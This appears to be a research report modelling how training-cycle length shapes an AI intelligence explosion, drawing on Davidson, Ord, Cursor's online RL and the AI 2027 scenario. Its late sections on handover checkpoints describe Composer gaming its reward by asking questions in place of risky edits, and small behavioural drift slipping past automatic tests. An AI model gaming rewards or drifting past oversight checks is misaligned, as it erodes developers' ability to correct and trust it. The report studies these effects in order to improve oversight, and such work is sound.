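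### Why 20% became a factor of three

Davidson attributes the gap between his two analyses to the length of training runs when full automation arrives. In the theoretical analysis, companies shorten their runs as software progress speeds up, before full automation. In the spreadsheet, training still takes 100 days even though software progress is ten times faster than before, as if automation had arrived suddenly. Using 30-day runs instead reduces the slowdown from about threefold to about twofold, which supports his explanation. Retraining should therefore be less of an obstacle if automation is gradual than if it is sudden.

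But twofold is still far from 20%, and I think the rest of the gap comes from a mistake in the count of six. Chan and colleagues' figures give *λ* − *β* = 0.39, so the pace doubles every 1/0.39, or 2.6, software doublings. Adding one for training time makes 3.6, an increase of nearly 40%. (Neither Chan and colleagues nor Davidson make this calculation.) On this count, retraining does slow progress more when acceleration is fast, as Davidson says.

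However, every software doubling, including the one that the company uses to shorten training, makes the next one harder to find. After 3.6 doublings, of which 2.6 have gone into more capable models, the extra research labour speeds up progress about twelve times. But all 3.6 doublings have made new ideas harder to find, which slows progress by about the same factor. As a result, the pace has barely changed, when it was supposed to have doubled.

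For the pace to double while training time halves, software has to double about 6.2 times, with 5.2 of those doublings going into more capable models. In general, the number of doublings needed is (1 + *λ*)/(*λ* − *β*), which is 1 + *λ* times the number without retraining. With *λ* at 1, as in Davidson's spreadsheets, retraining turns five doublings into ten, not six. This agrees well with the 30-day results, where the explosion takes about twice as long. The formula also suggests that retraining slows fast and slow explosions by about the same factor, and in the 100-day results that factor does stay between about 3 and 3.5 throughout.

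Davidson's main conclusion still holds after the correction. Progress accelerates whenever *λ* is larger than *β*, provided training can keep getting shorter, but it accelerates much more slowly than his 20% implies. With Chan and colleagues' figures, the corrected formula gives about 38 months instead of 17. By the end of those 38 months, a training run that used to take three months would have to take nine days.

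### Training from scratch

In Davidson's spreadsheet with retraining, the company keeps training the same AI, which improves a little every day, instead of replacing it. This is closer to online training than to a succession of frozen models. It also requires the company to apply each new discovery in the middle of training, which is often impossible when the discovery is a new architecture.

Ege Erdil made a version of the model in which the company must train each new AI from scratch. Davidson mentions it in one sentence and gives no results, but Davidson's numbers allow a rough guess at what would change. Suppose that on day 60 the company starts a fresh run on half of its chips, with algorithms four times as efficient as the original ones. Each day then adds the equivalent of 2% of the original training run. The new AI needs 50 days to match the original AI and 80 days to match what the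 continuously trained AI had reached on day 60. By then, the continuously trained AI will have improved further.

So training from scratch should slow the early part of an explosion even more. Discarding old training would matter less later, because once algorithms have improved a hundredfold, about one day of new training would achieve as much as the original 100 days. Each training run would still take time to finish.

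In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models today's research as depending on how capable AI was a fixed time ago. This delay represents the time it takes to train, test and deploy a successor. In his equation, a small extra improvement makes later research more productive, but some of the benefit is lost on the way to the next model, and further progress gets harder. Burtsev combines these effects into a "recursive reproduction number". When this number is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, much as an infection spreads when each patient infects more than one other person.

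The length of the wait doesn't affect whether the reproduction number is above 1, but it does limit how fast the improvements can grow. However much research the company does in each cycle, the extra improvement can't multiply by more than this number each cycle. If the number is 1.5, the limit is about fivefold a year with a three-month cycle and 1.5-fold a year with a one-year cycle. Adding researchers or chips doesn't raise the limit unless it also shortens the cycle or strengthens the feedback.

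Progress can be very fast even with a fixed wait. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, the feedback takes half a year, but AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years without feedback. Because 0.45 years is shorter than the wait, all of the feedback in that period comes from gains made before it began. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different possibilities, and says that no direct estimates of it exist.

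### Computing power for experiments

An intelligence explosion could stall if a growing number of AI researchers had to share a fixed number of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies shifted heavily towards computing, labour and computing can probably substitute for each other. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, abundant labour can make up for scarce chips, and if it is below 1, chips become a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58 when they measured computing power in the ordinary way, but −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The second estimate is indistinguishable from zero,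 which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, and for lack of better figures Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

More efficient algorithms don't automatically remove this bottleneck. They reduce the computation an experiment needs, but if the company uses the same gain to make its largest models more powerful, a near-full-size experiment needs as much computation as before. Shortening the training run does help, because if the largest run needs half the computation, the same research budget allows twice as many experiments close to its size. The doubling that Davidson sets aside for faster training might therefore also speed up research, a possibility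 that neither he nor Whitfill and Wu take into account.

In a middle case between the two estimates, chips limit research without stopping it. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's article, if computing power accounts for about two thirds of research output, effective returns fall about threefold, to below 1. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would become roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would fade even if training took no time. This seems to me a more serious threat to a software intelligence explosion than retraining, which lengthens the explosion but does not change the condition for it.

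### What the equations take for granted

The estimates of *r* come from years in which computing power was growing quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the apparent software progress may have come from the extra chips, in which case *r* would be lower once hardware stopped growing. They also say *r* could be higher, because most estimates ignore progress in post-training and scaffolds, and because a more capable AI might have ideas that no number of weaker ones would. Economists have tested equations of this kind mainly on industries that grow by a few percent a year, and Chan and colleagues doubt that the equations hold for the extremely large research workforces of an intelligence explosion.

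The most important assumption for the dispute about frozen models is that research labour is proportional to software quality. This implies that a better-trained AI is a better researcher and can do every part of the job. The equation has no separate term for what a researcher learns at work. If the frozen-skill objection is right, *E* stays close to the number of human researchers however good the software gets, and the equation predicts a slowdown. These calculations can therefore estimate how much waiting for the next generation slows progress, if frozen models can do the research. Experiments and company records are needed to determine whether they can.

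## What the length of the cycle does to the growth curve

If training time is ignored, Chan and colleagues' figures imply infinitely many doublings of software quality in about 19 months. The growth curve gets steeper until it is vertical, at a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord uses the word only in this sense. He asks what a real feedback loop would need to follow such a curve, and the answer depends mostly on how long each turn of the loop takes.

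### From a smooth curve to a staircase

Ord starts from a general version of the usual growth equation, d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). Here *A* is a measure of AI ability, and the speed of progress at any moment depends only on the ability reached by then. A small rise d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the whole climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity takes

*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity.

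If this integral is finite, the curve has a singularity at *t*\*. Economists usually take *f*(*A*) to be a constant times *A* raised to some exponent. An exponent of 1 gives exponential growth, and any higher exponent gives a singularity. In the notation of the earlier growth equation, the exponent is 1 + *λ* − *β*, so it is above 1 exactly when the returns to research effort are above 1.

Other functions can give faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. If *f*(*A*) is *A* log *A*, ability grows as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date. This could happen if each AI researcher became a little more productive as the number of researchers grew, because they could use each other's results. Such cases are rare with smooth equations, however. If the logarithm is raised to a power even slightly above 1, ability again reaches infinity in finite time.

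A smooth equation also assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord compares this feedback to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough for a smooth equation to describe well, but the steps in AI research can last months when a company has to retrain a model.

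Ord therefore replaces the curve with a staircase. Let *A*ₙ be the ability of the AI after *n* turns of the loop. The next turn adds an amount that depends on that ability:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

Each turn also has a cycle length, *T*ₙ. The date at which turn *n* ends is the sum of the cycle lengths up to then, and ability stays the same between those dates. This suits frozen models rather well, since the model doing the research doesn't change until its successor takes over.

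### When infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time

Ord's theorem gives two conditions for a singularity in this model. The cycle lengths must shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and ability must grow without bound as the cycles go on. Together the conditions are sufficient, and neither is enough alone.

If the cycle lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is finite at every date. If ability has an upper bound, no number of cycles can take it past that bound. But if the cycle lengths add up to a finite time and ability has no upper bound, ability reaches any given level before that time is up.

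An unlimited number of cycles can fit into a finite time only if the cycles shorten fast enough. If cycle *n* takes 12/*n* months, so that the cycles last 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3, the first hundred take a little over five years, and the total keeps rising without limit. If cycle *n* takes 12/*n*² months instead, all the cycles fit into less than 20 months. A steady percentage reduction is also fast enough. If the first cycle takes three months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the total is 30 months.

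In this model, the improvement in each cycle matters much less than how quickly the cycles shorten. Ord describes a loop that multiplies ability by 2 to the power *A* every cycle but never reaches a singularity, because its cycle lengths shrink only as 1/*n*. Another loop adds just 1/*n* to ability in cycle *n* but does reach a singularity, because its cycle lengths shrink slightly faster than 1/*n*.

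Ord gives a version of a simple example from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the infinite series ends after four years. The AI doesn't have to learn anything, because the same program is running on faster machines. If its speed rose smoothly instead of jumping at each doubling, a case Ord does not compare, the singularity would come after about 2.9 years. Holding the AI researchers' speed fixed within each cycle therefore delays the singularity but does not prevent it.

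Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used smooth equations and slower computers. In his model, the cost of computing halved every four years at first, and every two years once artificial computer scientists had doubled the size of the research community. If ten million dollars a year was spent on adding more of them, the equations reached infinity in about 11 years. He did not believe this result, writing that infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that these equations assumed computing costs would keep falling exponentially. He still thought the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

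### A fixed cycle

If every cycle takes the same time, or if cycles have any minimum length, infinitely many cycles would take infinite time. A singularity is then impossible, but growth can still be faster than exponential.

Suppose a company freezes its model for three months at a time, then replaces it at once with a successor that includes every improvement found so far. Chan and colleagues did not calculate this case, but their figures imply that after a year software would be about 5 times as good as at the start, compared with 13 times on the smooth curve. In month 19, when the smooth curve reaches infinity, the frozen model in use would be only about 18 times as good as the original. But each cycle multiplies ability by more than the one before, by 1.4 in the first cycle and by about 19 in the twelfth, so after three years the model would be more than 300,000 times as good as the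 original. The equations have no ceiling, so the later figures are unrealistic, but a fixed cycle clearly does not make growth slow.

By the twelfth cycle, ability is doubling about every three weeks on average, even though a cycle still takes three months. Ord warns against confusing the doubling time with the cycle length. The doubling time can fall towards zero while the cycle length stays the same, and only the cycle length determines whether a singularity is possible. This is one reason he wants developers to report the cycle length.

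A company could also train several models at once and finish one every week, making the steps of the staircase very small. The limit would still apply. Ord also considers a fixed delay *T*, as Burtsev does. Within any period of length *T*, the speed of progress depends only on abilities from before that period. Those are all finite, so ability cannot reach infinity during that period or the next one.

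The same argument applies to a suggestion from a reader of Forethought's newsletter to replace the single line of models with a population. Models would compete for computing time, split into lineages and recombine, and those that contributed little would die out. The reader expected this to produce faster growth than a single line and to level off later. That seems plausible, since one lineage can run into a dead end that another avoids. However, every descendant still takes time to train, so a population could improve more per cycle but would still face the limit on the curve. The reader accepted that it might not produce a singularity.

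### Where the acceleration stops

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle lengths can get arbitrarily close to zero. Training, experiments and safety tests take time, and the minimum they set is probably much longer than the one set by physics. Another reader pointed out that no cycle can be shorter than the Planck time, the shortest time with a clear meaning in current physics, but that is about 50 powers of ten shorter than a training run, so it would not matter in practice.

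If there is a minimum, Ord finds the following course of events plausible:

- At first, human researchers drive exponential growth at roughly today's pace.
- AI then does more and more of the research, and cycles get shorter. The growth rate keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential.
- Once cycles cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
- Finally, AI approaches some ceiling and progress levels off.

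The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord lists things that might stop progress earlier, such as the limits of silicon chips or neural networks and a lack of training data in some fields. An explosion could even stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

During the second phase, it would be hard to predict when the phase would end. In the example where each cycle is 10% shorter than the last, the singularity would come in month 30 with no minimum cycle length. With a minimum of one week, the curve would be the same until about month 28, so the company could not tell from the first two years of measurements which curve it was on.

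Ord also cautions that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. This would happen if some measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. A measure can also reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. A model that completed every task of the kind METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

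The exponential phase in Ord's account depends on the assumption that a cycle improves AI by the same proportion however short it is, which I doubt. With a 20% improvement per cycle, three-month cycles give about 2.1-fold growth a year and one-month cycles give 8.9-fold. But a one-month cycle gives the model only a third as long to find improvements. To keep the gain at 20%, research would have to speed up as much as training did. That happens in Solomonoff's example, where faster computers make the researchers faster, but a shorter training run does not by itself speed up research.

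Ord treats the length of a cycle and the gain from it as independent conditions, but they are linked if the amount of research depends on the time available. Shorter cycles then bring the staircase closer to the smooth curve but cannot raise it above that curve, as long as better models do at least as much research as worse ones. A singularity would require both a growth equation that produces one when progress is smooth and cycles that shrink fast enough.

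### Danger without a singularity

The process could still be dangerous without a singularity. Ord's example is a steady tenfold speed-up, in which the curve keeps the shape it would have had with human researchers but AI advances as far in a year as it otherwise would in a decade. He expects AI to speed up more than safety research or society's ability to respond. People would also have less chance to learn from the harm done by weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. A misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could pass those goals on to its successors. A lead of a few months would also put a company much further ahead of its rivals in AI ability than it would at the slower pace.

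Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion don't depend on a singularity. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects a year with as much progress as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the chance of more than three years' progress in under a year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years' progress in that time at about 20%.

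In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord called an intelligence explosion unlikely but credible. He also played down the exact shape of the curve, which may hardly matter if AI levels off not far above its present ability. He said it matters a great deal whether an exponential doubles every week or every decade, and that theory is often little help in determining which.

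### Three months, one month and one day

A simple example, which is original to this report and not taken from Ord, shows how the cycle length affects ordinary exponential growth. Suppose that research output is proportional to the ability of the model in use, and that ability would grow 16-fold a year, doubling every three months, if every improvement took effect immediately.

If the model is instead frozen for three months, it works at a constant rate, because its discoveries don't make it a better researcher. By the end it has found improvements worth 69% of its ability, whereas continuous updates would have given 100%. The other 31% would have come from using earlier improvements in later research during the same three months. If a successor with all the improvements takes over immediately, ability has risen 1.69-fold, and four cycles give 1.69⁴, or about 8.2-fold growth in a year.

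With *n* equal cycles a year, the annual growth factor is (1 + 2.77/*n*)ⁿ, where 2.77 is the natural logarithm of 16. This is the formula for compound interest, with each handover to a new model corresponding to a date when the bank pays interest.

| Time between handovers | Gain per cycle | Growth in a year | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 277% | 3.8-fold | 6.3 months |
| Three months | 69% | 8.2-fold | 3.9 months |
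| One month | 23% | 12.1-fold | 3.3 months |
| One day | 0.8% | 15.8-fold | 3.0 months |
| None (continuous) | – | 16-fold | 3.0 months |

Shortening the cycle from three months to one recovers about half of the lost growth. Daily updates recover nearly all of it, so updating more often would add almost nothing here. Because each cycle's gain shrinks along with its length, even infinitely short cycles would only produce the smooth exponential.

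Freezing models between updates slows growth only slightly at the start of an acceleration, but much more once progress is very fast. If continuous updates would give twofold growth a year, three-month cycles would still give 1.9-fold growth. If continuous updates would give 256-fold growth a year, three-month cycles would give only 32-fold.

The example's most generous assumption is that the successor takes over at once. Suppose instead that a new training run starts every three months, takes three months, and can't use anything discovered after it starts. The old model keeps doing research during each run. Growth then settles at about 4.7-fold a year, well below 8.2-fold. With one-month runs that start every month, growth is about 8.4-fold a year.

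These results depend mostly on how out of date the model in use is. When the successor takes over at once, a model on a three-month cycle is missing six weeks of discoveries on average. Adding a three-month training run raises that to four and a half months. A company that released models more often without shortening its training runs would therefore gain less than the table suggests.

The example is too pessimistic in that it leaves out better tools, instructions and scaffolds, which can help a frozen model in the middle of a cycle. If half of the improvements took effect immediately and the other half waited for the next model, three-month cycles with an instant handover would give 11.2-fold growth. But the example also leaves out the chips that frequent training would take away from experiments, and it assumes that better models can fully make up for ideas getting harder to find.

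The three-month case is a fairly direct counterexample to the objection about speed, because monthly progress rises by 69% each time a new model takes over. Freezing the models slows progress, and a minimum cycle length rules out a singularity, but progress keeps compounding as long as each new model is better at research than the one it replaces.

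## How long a model generation takes in practice

The three-month cycle in those examples was an assumption. Frontier companies don't routinely publish the time between starting to use a model in their research and replacing it with a successor it helped improve, so outsiders have to estimate it from the length of training runs and from release dates. Cursor does describe its whole cycle, but for much smaller updates to its coding models.

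### The parts of a cycle

In a full generation, researchers, human or AI, look for improvements, and the company prepares data, pretrains a base model, post-trains it, tests the result, and puts it to work on research. Post-training has to wait for the base model, and the final tests have to wait for the finished one. But research can continue throughout, and while a pretraining run occupies the chips, engineers can build practice environments for the new model's post-training or filter data for the next run. They can also begin some tests on checkpoints saved during training.

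Because of this overlap, a company can produce new models much more often than an improvement can complete the loop. Suppose, for illustration, that data preparation takes one month, pretraining four and a half, post-training one and a half and testing one. Each model takes eight months to build, but if the company starts building one every three months, its researchers also get a new one every three months.

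The first of these models starts work in month 8. If it soon finds a better architecture, the company can use that architecture in the project that runs from month 9 to month 17. The improvement then takes nine months to reach the company's research, and two other models come out in the meantime without it. A better post-training method can reach the research sooner. The model due in month 11 doesn't begin post-training until two weeks after the first model starts work, so it can use a method found quickly, which would then reach the research after three months.

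At this company, the cycle takes three months for one kind of improvement and nine for another. The interval between releases can therefore be much shorter than the time an improvement takes to complete the cycle.

### How long training runs last

Emberson and Edelman (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. The models' training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). Emberson and Edelman expected training times to stop growing at around nine months, which the trend would reach in about May 2027, though that date is very uncertain (interval August 2025 to September 2029). Working back from May 2027 along the trend gives a training run of about four and a half months in mid-2025.

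The nine-month limit comes from the cost of starting too early. A company that wants a model by a certain date can start now and train for longer, or wait and train for less time with better algorithms and chips. If the technology improves at a continuous rate *g* per year and a run of *T* years can use only what existed when it began, the effective amount of training is proportional to

*T* × e^(−*gT*)

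This is largest when *T* is 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches the published central estimate.

The same formula gives shorter runs when progress is faster. With the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use for training efficiency, the best run length falls to 5.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast as Epoch AI assumed, the best length would be about 32 days. Neither group makes these calculations. A company would therefore want shorter runs during an intelligence explosion, because a long run would be out of date before it finished. This makes Davidson's spreadsheet with 30-day runs, where the explosion takes 10 months, more realistic than his version with 100-day runs, where it takes 16 months.

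The formula is a simplification. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips in the middle of a run, and they can sometimes change the data too. The formula also optimizes only for the best model at a given date. A company whose models do its research has a further reason to finish early, because the old model does the research until the new one is ready.

So far, however, companies have made models more capable partly by training them for longer. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Companies made most of those choices when AI did little of their research, and they may choose shorter runs once a month's delay means a month without a better AI researcher.

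### Release dates in 2026

Models came out much more often in 2026 than training runs of four or five months would suggest. Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were updates of that model. The two are identical apart from Fable's safeguards for general use, and were released on June 9, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The next version came out on September 1, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and the one after that on November 9.

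| Model | Available from | Time since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (limited access) | early April | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 9 | 2 months |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 12 weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 10 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 2 months |

Google was faster still, with four models in the seven weeks to mid-November. A typical pretraining run takes longer than that, so these models cannot be four successive generations, each helping to pretrain the next. They must have come from overlapping runs, shared base models, or runs much shorter than the trend.

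It is hard to tell which of Anthropic's releases had a new base model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the models as upgrades. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the training summary in their system card, the company's report on training and testing, and those in earlier cards. Fable 5.1 cost the same per token as Fable 5, while Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less and produces text up to 30% faster. A smaller or better-designed base model could explain the lower price and higher speed, but so could more efficient software for running the old one.

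OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), provided a better clue in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well the company's base models predict text they have not seen. Developers measure this before post-training, so a different score indicates different pretraining. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, count 13 models since GPT-3.5 in 2022. That averages one every four or five months, a reasonable rough estimate of how often OpenAI has had a new base model, though the company may have left some out.

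GPT-6.2 Astra appears on OpenAI's chart, which the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) reproduces in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model may therefore have had pretraining that GPT-6 Astra did not. But OpenAI could have either started a new run or continued training an existing base model, and a single score is not enough to tell which it did. If GPT-6.2 came from a new run of several months, that run began before GPT-6 was released, so the released GPT-6 could have had little influence on its design.

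Even exact run lengths would not show how much training time slows progress. Chan and colleagues say that direct evidence on this is lacking. It might come from a company's records of when each improvement was ready and when the first model that used it started doing research. Faster training would help a great deal if good ideas regularly waited six months for a pretraining run, but much less if the company spent those six months on experiments to find out whether the ideas worked.

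### Shortening the cycle

The most direct way to get a new generation sooner is to keep the base model and repeat only the post-training. Cursor has done this openly with its Composer models. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2 came out in March 2026 and was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started again from the same Kimi checkpoint, trained for longer on harder and more varied tasks, and added new training methods. The article describes Composer 2.5 as a rival to the coding models of much larger companies at a fraction of the price.

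A company that relied only on repeated post-training would miss improvements from pretraining, which have recently been large. Cotra and Denain calculate that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Companies are therefore more likely to use repeated post-training between pretraining runs than in place of them.

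A company can also use gains in training efficiency to finish a run sooner instead of making the model more capable. Cutting a run from four and a half months to one month requires efficiency to double a little more than twice. At one doubling every 4.5 months, that takes about ten months of progress, all used for speed. Using more chips at once also shortens the run, without giving up any capability, if the work can be spread across them, but those chips are then unavailable for experiments.

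Some improvements, such as the tools and scaffolds that Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed in 2023, need no retraining. They don't shorten a model generation, but they matter most when generations are long.

A company could also feed its models' work back into training regularly. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short blog post, describes a hypothetical in which Anthropic collects successful sessions from its coding tool, Claude Code, and adds them to the training of a new model every month. The author expects this to produce very strong coding agents but not to automate whole jobs. Training would improve the model's general knowledge of how things work, but its knowledge of where a particular project stands would still exist only in its context. A new model that took over a half-finished series of experiments would still depend on notes.

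### Retraining every few hours

Cursor's fastest cycles take hours. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trains it on whether users accept the suggestions. In a simplified version of their method, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If a user will accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

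0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

This kind of reinforcement learning needs data from the version it is about to change. After each update, Cursor has to give the new version to users and see what they do with it before it can calculate the next update. Each step takes one and a half to two hours.

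The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the measured improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. That is useful in an editor, but a much smaller achievement than learning to write code the old model could not.

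Composer does longer pieces of work, and its cycle takes about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the steps:

- Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint.
- It turns the users' reactions into rewards, such as whether they keep an edit or send an annoyed reply.
- It calculates how to change the weights and updates them.
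- It runs the new checkpoint through a set of automatic tests, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

In a test on live users, Composer 1.5's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but a company that can make several updates a day may be able to accumulate many of them.

Cursor can work this quickly because every user supplies the same kind of training signal. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, points out that Tab learns only to predict which edits people accept, and does so from hundreds of millions of examples a day. Each weight update extracts very little from a single example. One person's session might teach a new colleague a lot about how the company works, but it contains too little data to train a model in the same way. The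 essay says its author had not seen any deployed model that learned different things for different users.

The time needed to collect enough feedback depends on its volume. By a rough calculation, measuring an acceptance rate of about 30% to within 0.3 percentage points takes some 90,000 suggestions. If one Tab request in ten leads to a visible suggestion, Cursor gets that many in about three minutes. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers who each judged ten pieces of AI work a day would need nine days to collect as many judgments, and far longer if it wanted separate measurements for data filtering, architecture and the choice of experiments.

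A company may also wait weeks to find out whether a new training method works at scale, whereas most Composer users react within an hour. If the company updated the model every five hours in the meantime, the result would reflect choices made by a version more than a hundred updates old. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from older versions is harder and makes it easier to push a behaviour too far. Cycles of a few hours could therefore improve the parts of AI research that give quick feedback of a similar kind, such as writing code that passes its tests. Retraining more often would not let a company learn any sooner from decisions that take weeks to prove right or wrong.

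### The handover as a checkpoint

Before a new generation replaces the old one, its developer can test it and hold it back if necessary. Anthropic did this with the first Mythos model. According to Axios, the company initially judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for general use, and it released a public version less than three months after giving a handful of organisations access.

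Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and can use a model for research even if they never release it, so the decision that matters for an intelligence explosion comes before the public release. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test models before internal use, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They add that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify what the company has to report.

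Such a checkpoint also depends on who judges the results. Anthropic itself decides whether a new model has crossed one of its risk thresholds. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's decisions on biological risk for Mythos 5.2 but disagreed with its conclusion that the model had not crossed an autonomy threshold.

Shorter training runs leave researchers less time to test a model during training, even if the finished model is just as capable. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a LessWrong forum post, notes that such tests can include examining the model's internal workings or giving it "honeypots", situations that tempt it to misbehave.

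With a five-hour cycle, only automatic tests are practical, and small changes can slip through them. Composer learned that it could avoid bad rewards by asking the user a question instead of attempting a risky edit. The share of its responses that contained edits began to fall, and would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. Suppose a test compares each version only with the one before it and ignores differences of 1%. If every update made the model 1% less likely to edit, every version would pass, but after a month of five-hour cycles the model would make fewer than a quarter as many edits. Testers can catch this drift by also comparing new versions with a fixed older one. For frontier models that change continuously, a regulator could similarly test one version a month and require the company to be able to go back to it.

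Ord suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. His reason is that generation time strongly affects how an intelligence explosion would unfold. Regulators would also need to know how quickly generation times are falling and how much further they could fall.

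A single figure could mislead regulators. The company in the earlier illustration could truthfully report a new model every three months, even though its pretraining improvements took nine. A regulator could calculate both cycle lengths if companies reported, for each model, when they fixed the pretraining plan, when pretraining ended, when the model began to work on research, and which earlier model helped to prepare it.

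Companies may resist publishing even that much. Anthropic gave evaluators access to internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Dates reveal less than research results, but a rival that knew roughly how many chips a company had could use the length of a training run to estimate how much computation went into the model. Chan and colleagues' proposal would partly avoid this problem, because companies would report the figures to governments and outside auditors instead of publishing them.

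## Scenario forecasts that assume continuous training

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is the best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain updates its main model every day from January 2027, and superintelligence arrives that December. If the explosion depends on these daily updates, the scenario is a poor guide to what would happen at companies that replace their models every few months.

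### How OpenBrain trains its models

OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025 and uses it mainly to speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues call "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer already, because OpenBrain frequently trains Agent-1 on more data or partly retrains it to fix a weakness. For example, if Agent-1 is much better at Python than at obscure programming languages, OpenBrain generates practice data in those languages. Big training runs are still slow, and the largest one that OpenBrain's new data centres could manage would take 150 days.

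In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-2 appears in January 2027 and is "built to never really finish training". OpenBrain trains it almost continuously by reinforcement learning on video games, coding problems and research tasks. Each day's version produces data that OpenBrain uses to train the next day's version. By March, three huge data centres full of Agent-2 copies are producing training data, and two more are updating the weights.

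Thousands of Agent-2 copies also do research, and in March they make two breakthroughs that go into Agent-3. The first lets the model reason and remember without writing everything down. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 17 bits of information, while the lists of numbers inside a model hold far more. Agent-3 can feed those lists back into itself and store them in long-term memory banks.

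The other breakthrough, iterated distillation and amplification, is a better way to learn from solved tasks. OpenBrain lets the model think for a long time, or runs many copies and keeps the best answer. It then trains the model to reach the same answer quickly, and repeats this with the improved model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned in a similar way. The method requires a reliable way to recognise good answers, and the AI Futures Project assumes that by 2027 models can judge even fairly subjective work.

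In June, OpenBrain decides not to start new giant training runs and relies on near-continuous reinforcement learning instead. Agent-4 arrives in September. It starts as a copy of Agent-3, with the same pretraining, and then gets much more and better post-training.

| Date | Main model | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
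| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
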